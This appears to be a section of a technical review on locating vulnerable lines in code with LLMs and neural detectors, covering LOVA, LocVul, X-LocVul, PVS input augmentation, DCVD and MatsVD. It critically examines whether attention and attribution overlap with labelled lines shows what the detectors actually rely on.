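1. Number the lines of the program and put it in a prompt that asks the model to look for vulnerabilities. This is the base prompt.
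2. For every line, make a second prompt that also tells the model to "pay attention to" that line's number.
3. Run the model on each prompt and keep only the attention that the last token gives to earlier tokens.
4. Add up the heads in each layer, then add up the tokens on each line. The result is one number per line and layer.
5. Subtract the base prompt's numbers from the highlighted prompt's. Keep the differences for the highlighted line and for the lines of instructions.
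6. Give these differences, for all lines in order, to a small recurrent network trained on labelled lines. A line counts as vulnerable if the network's output is above 0.5.

Suppose in one layer, line 4 goes from 0.03 in the base prompt to 0.09 when highlighted, a change of 0.06, while line 5 goes from 0.03 to 0.04, a change of 0.01. With five lines of instructions and 32 layers, the recurrent network would receive 6 × 32 = 192 such changes for each line of code. A 60-line program requires 61 runs of the LLM.

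The idea came from exploratory tests in which Li and colleagues inserted a flaw at line 70 of a program. With the base prompt, the LLM wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92, which had received more attention than other lines. When the prompt pointed to line 70, the model identified the flaw and its attention to that line rose sharply. Highlighting the same line in the harmless version raised attention to it much less.

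The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on seven datasets. The baselines were prompts for the same model to identify the vulnerable lines, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The last column below gives the F1 from flagging every line, calculated as 2g/(L + g), where L is a dataset's average number of lines and g is its average number of labelled lines. These values are not published results, and they are approximate because the averages are rounded.

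| Dataset | Lines | Labelled | LOVA | Direct answer | Step-by-step | Every line flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, C/C++ functions | 60 | 4 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| CVEFixes, C files | 230 | 5 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| CVEFixes, Java methods | 23 | 3 | 34.6 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| CVEFixes, Java files | 168 | 7 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| CVEFixes, Python methods | 29 | 4 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 24.2 |
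| CVEFixes, Python files | 203 | 6 | 18.1 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| SmartFix, Solidity contracts | 119 | 1 | 80.0 | 5.5 | 35.1 | 1.7 |

LOVA has the highest F1 on every dataset, but its headline gains are over weak baselines. The "5.3×" gain is LOVA's 15.5 against 2.9 for step-by-step reasoning on C files. The best baseline there was rStar, which generates and cross-checks several lines of reasoning. It scored 6.0, so LOVA's gain over it is 2.6×. The "14.6×" gain is 80.0 against 5.5 on smart contracts, where step-by-step reasoning reached 35.1. Outside the smart contracts, the models' direct answers were only about as good as flagging every line.

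On BigVul, LOVA ranked a labelled line first in 24.5% of functions, compared with 23.0% for step-by-step reasoning. With two other LLMs, its lead over the better baseline was 0.5 percentage points. Differences this small could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 functions. Much of the F1 gain on BigVul may therefore come from choosing better how many lines to flag.

The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using attention from the benefit of training on labels, because LOVA's recurrent network learns from labelled lines and the baselines do not. Li and colleagues tested variants with a different way of highlighting, cruder compression of the attention, or a network that considers each line alone. The cruder compression lowered performance most, reducing F1 on C files from 15.5 to 6.3, so the details of the attention carry useful information. But every variant still trained on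 the labels, and the study lacks a control that trains the same network on each line's length, position and text without attention.

LOVA is designed to locate vulnerable lines better, and it doesn't test what an LLM relies on. Every program in the experiments contains a flaw, so the model makes no "vulnerable" or "harmless" verdict to explain. The scores measure how the model responds to an instruction that the ordinary prompt doesn't contain. The recurrent network could also learn that attention falls on vulnerable lines and still locate them well. The base prompt in the exploratory test is more informative about reliance, because there the attention went to the lines that the model wrongly named.

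### Asking for the lines directly

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues locate flaws without attribution scores. In LocVul, a fine-tuned CodeBERT first flags a function as vulnerable. CodeT5, a model that turns one text into another, then generates the vulnerable lines after training on functions paired with their labelled lines. If a generated line doesn't occur in the function, LocVul replaces it with the most similar line that does.

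They compared LocVul with the attention of the same CodeBERT classifier on BigVul, averaging over ten runs:

| Measure | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a labelled line in the top ten | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Labelled lines found in the top ten | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.794 | 0.436 |
| Median false alarms before the first labelled line | 0 | 2 |
| Code to read to find 20% of vulnerable lines | 0.57% | 0.61% |

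The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first labelled line ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. LocVul's 0.794 is close to the 82.8% of functions in which it succeeds, so it usually either ranks a labelled line first or misses the flaw. The generated lines matched the labelled ones exactly for about 60% of vulnerable functions. The two methods barely differ in the last row, probably because that measure depends heavily on which functions come first, and both methods use the same classifier to rank functions.

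LocVul clearly locates the labelled lines better on this dataset, though copies of test functions in BigVul's training data may help a model that learns to write out labelled lines. The result doesn't show that attention is a worse explanation. The classifier's F1 of 0.91 is similar to that of the LineVul versions that probably rely on spacing, and a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on spacing should rank the labelled lines poorly.

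In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh examined a similar pipeline and found that 90.83% of the generated statements matched no source line exactly, even after normalisation. Choosing the source line with the most similar text put a labelled line first in 83.79% of cases, compared with 41.60% when only exact matches counted. A separate ranking recorded as "raw generation" reached 83.06%, so they don't claim that matching statements to source lines improved on it.

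Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Fewer than one statement in ten matches a source line, yet exact matching succeeds in 41.60% of cases. Both figures can be correct only if they count different units, such as statements and functions, or compare the text differently. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues also used CodeT5, but replacing unmatched lines raised their top-ten figure only from 80.6% to 82.8%. The 90.83% figure may therefore depend strongly on how the program compares two pieces of text. In other pipelines too, projection always produces a real line, but it may be the wrong one.

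In both pipelines, one model flags the function and a different model outputs the lines, so even a correct line doesn't show why the detector flagged the function. Le and Huynh's detectors did no better than chance at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their patched versions, with a paired accuracy of 49.7% to 50.3%. The full system can therefore output the right line even though its detector can't detect that a flaw has been removed.

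A single LLM that gives both the verdict and the line has a similar problem. It could flag `parse_record` because the coding style resembles that of a project with many known flaws, then name the `memcpy` when asked for the line because copying calls are often the answer. Both answers would be correct even though the verdict came from a spurious cue. If the model gives the line first, it can use the line to reach its verdict, but it may not.

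Le and Huynh also gave a small LLM, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the correct line and the correct type of weakness for 50 functions. Two raters found unsupported claims in 87% of its explanations, compared with 90% when it had only the function. Current models explain code much better. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, reviewers rated an average of 98.6% of GPT-5.4's explanations as fully correct. But an explanation can be right about the code without describing what caused the verdict. Testing that would require changing the named line and checking whether the verdict changes.

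### Adding risky statements to the input

After finding little overlap between what detectors relied on and potentially vulnerable statements (PVS), Steenhoek and colleagues tried to change this by adding information about these statements to the input and fine-tuning the models again. One version, Mark, puts special tokens around each token of a PVS. The other, Prepend, copies the statements to the front of the function, so a function containing `malloc(10);` begins with a copy of that call, followed by a separator and the original code.

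Prepend raised F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.57 points, and Mark raised it in 7. The inserted text counts toward the 512-token limit, so long functions lose some of their code. That may explain why CodeT5's F1 with Mark fell to 4.67% on Devign.

Six of Prepend's 11 gains are on D2A and Devign, where every resulting F1 score is still below that of a detector that flags every function (about 70% and 63%). A detector could raise its F1 there just by flagging more functions. The results on ReVeal are better evidence, because only about 10% of its functions are vulnerable and F1 rose for all four models, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. On BigVul, F1 rose for only one model.

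The measured overlap with PVS rose much more, by 51% to 232% for attention and 36% to 111% for the attribution methods. Steenhoek and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models learned to use the risky statements. However, they also counted the copied tokens as PVS, which raises the overlap even if the model has learned nothing.

Suppose PVS make up a share q of a function's tokens. An unrelated set of the same size has a Jaccard index of about q/(2 − q). If the program copies all the PVS to the front and nothing gets cut off, their share of the input becomes 2q/(1 + q). Putting this share into the same formula gives

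$$\frac{2q/(1+q)}{2 - 2q/(1+q)} = q$$

With q = 0.2, the chance level increases by 80%, from 0.11 to 0.20. The increase is always below 100% under these assumptions, so it can't fully explain the largest rise. The rest could come from attention to the copied text, which stands out because of its position. Measuring the overlap on the original function alone would separate these effects from a real change in how the model uses the code.

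Overlap with the paths reported by the static analyser fell after the change, and Steenhoek and colleagues couldn't explain why. Attention may have moved from the code along the path to the copied statements. They also tried to give PVS higher attention weights directly and to annotate sources and sinks, but neither attempt brought a general improvement in performance.

Other methods predict which lines matter and use that prediction to steer the detector. *LOSVER* first predicts which lines developers are likely to modify, then gives those lines more importance in training and use. Accuracy on Devign rose by about four percentage points. *Learning to Focus* (2025) extracts only the relevant context, on the grounds that models are more likely to learn spurious patterns when a flaw takes up only a few lines of a long function.

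Trimming also changes the overlap expected by chance. If a function has 60 lines, four of them labelled, and the program keeps 20 lines including those four, the labelled share rises from 7% to 20%. Overlap may be higher after trimming for this reason alone.

### Training on the agreement itself

Pintore and colleagues propose going further and using Detection Alignment (DA) as part of the training objective. They leave this to future work and give no formula. A simple version would be

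$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(1 - DA)$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers and λ sets how much agreement counts. Suppose line 4 of `parse_record` scores 0.5 and the other lines score 2.5 in total, so DA is 0.5/3.5 = 0.14. If training raises line 4 to 1 and lowers the others to a total of 1, DA becomes 1/2 and the penalty falls by 0.36λ.

The detector can achieve this reduction without using line 4 any more than before. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to move its attention away from pronouns while still relying on them, and the same kind of training could move attention toward labelled lines. A penalty based on integrated gradients or AttnLRP would be harder to satisfy this way because those scores depend on the model's output, but training could still lower the penalty through errors in the scores.

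*DCVD* (2026) comes close to supervising attention with labelled lines. The model has one branch that classifies the function and another that scores lines. In the second branch, a self-attention layer and a small network give each token a score, and the program averages these scores over each line. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distribution over lines and the labelled one:

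$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_l p_l \log \frac{p_l}{\hat{p}_l}$$

In the usual form of this measure, p is the labelled distribution. If line 4 is the only labelled line, the loss is −log of the share predicted for that line, which is 1.39 for a share of 0.25 and 0.11 for a share of 0.9. The labels therefore train the output of the line branch, not the attention weights. The other branch produces the function's verdict, so accurate line scores don't show that the verdict depends on those lines.

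*MatsVD* (Weng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses labels and attention separately. Its model lets a statement attend only to itself and to statements connected to it by data or control flow. It adds minus infinity to the other attention scores before softmax, which makes their weights zero. A classifier trained on labelled statements then predicts which statements are vulnerable.

On BigVul, MatsVD reached an F1 of 86% for statements and ranked a vulnerable statement first in 93% of cases. The reported improvements imply that the best earlier method scored about 70% and 86%. These are strong results for locating vulnerable statements, but the mask forces attention in that layer to follow the program's dependencies, so finding that pattern would not be evidence of anything the model learned.

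The same problem applies to any agreement that researchers train for. Suppose 80% of detectors that rely on the flaw get an overlap well above chance, compared with 10% of the others. A high overlap is then eight times as likely if the detector relies on the flaw. If training on labelled lines raises both percentages to 95%, a high overlap no longer helps distinguish the two kinds of detector.

Testing on new functions doesn't solve this by itself. It shows that the detector learned to predict which lines get labelled, which in BigVul means the lines a fix is likely to change. The detector could score lines on that basis and still use spacing to decide whether a function is vulnerable.

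### Tests that the training did not target

Evidence about reliance has to come from something the training didn't reward directly. These tests would help, all on functions from projects that the detector hasn't met in training:

- Mask the labelled lines and measure the fall in the predicted probability, then do the same with random lines of similar length. The fall for labelled lines should exceed the fall for random ones by more than it did before the agreement training.
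- Compare each vulnerable function with its fixed version, including repairs written by hand in a style that the dataset doesn't use. The verdict should change when the flaw goes.
- Reformat the code and rename its variables. Neither change should affect the verdict much.
- Score the lines with an attribution method that played no part in training. If training used attention, use integrated gradients.
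- Use another kind of label. A detector trained on lines changed by the fix should also give high scores to the statements an attacker can exploit, including those that the fix left alone.

The comparison with fixed versions is probably the most useful test, and it also works for closed models. The masking test gives the most direct evidence about particular lines, although it produces unnatural code.

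Another control is to train a second detector to give high attention scores to randomly chosen lines. If it learns to do this and classifies functions as well as the first detector, the scores can change without affecting the verdict. The first detector's high agreement with the labelled lines would then not be evidence that it relies on the flaw.

The tests should include every vulnerable function, even those the detector misses. When Le and Huynh applied a detector to later code with its original threshold, it found none of the vulnerable functions in any of five runs. Its ROC-AUC was still 0.782, so its probabilities retained some information about which functions were vulnerable. DA scores missed functions as zero, so it would have been zero in every run. A masking test on the probabilities could still have shown whether the labelled lines affected them.
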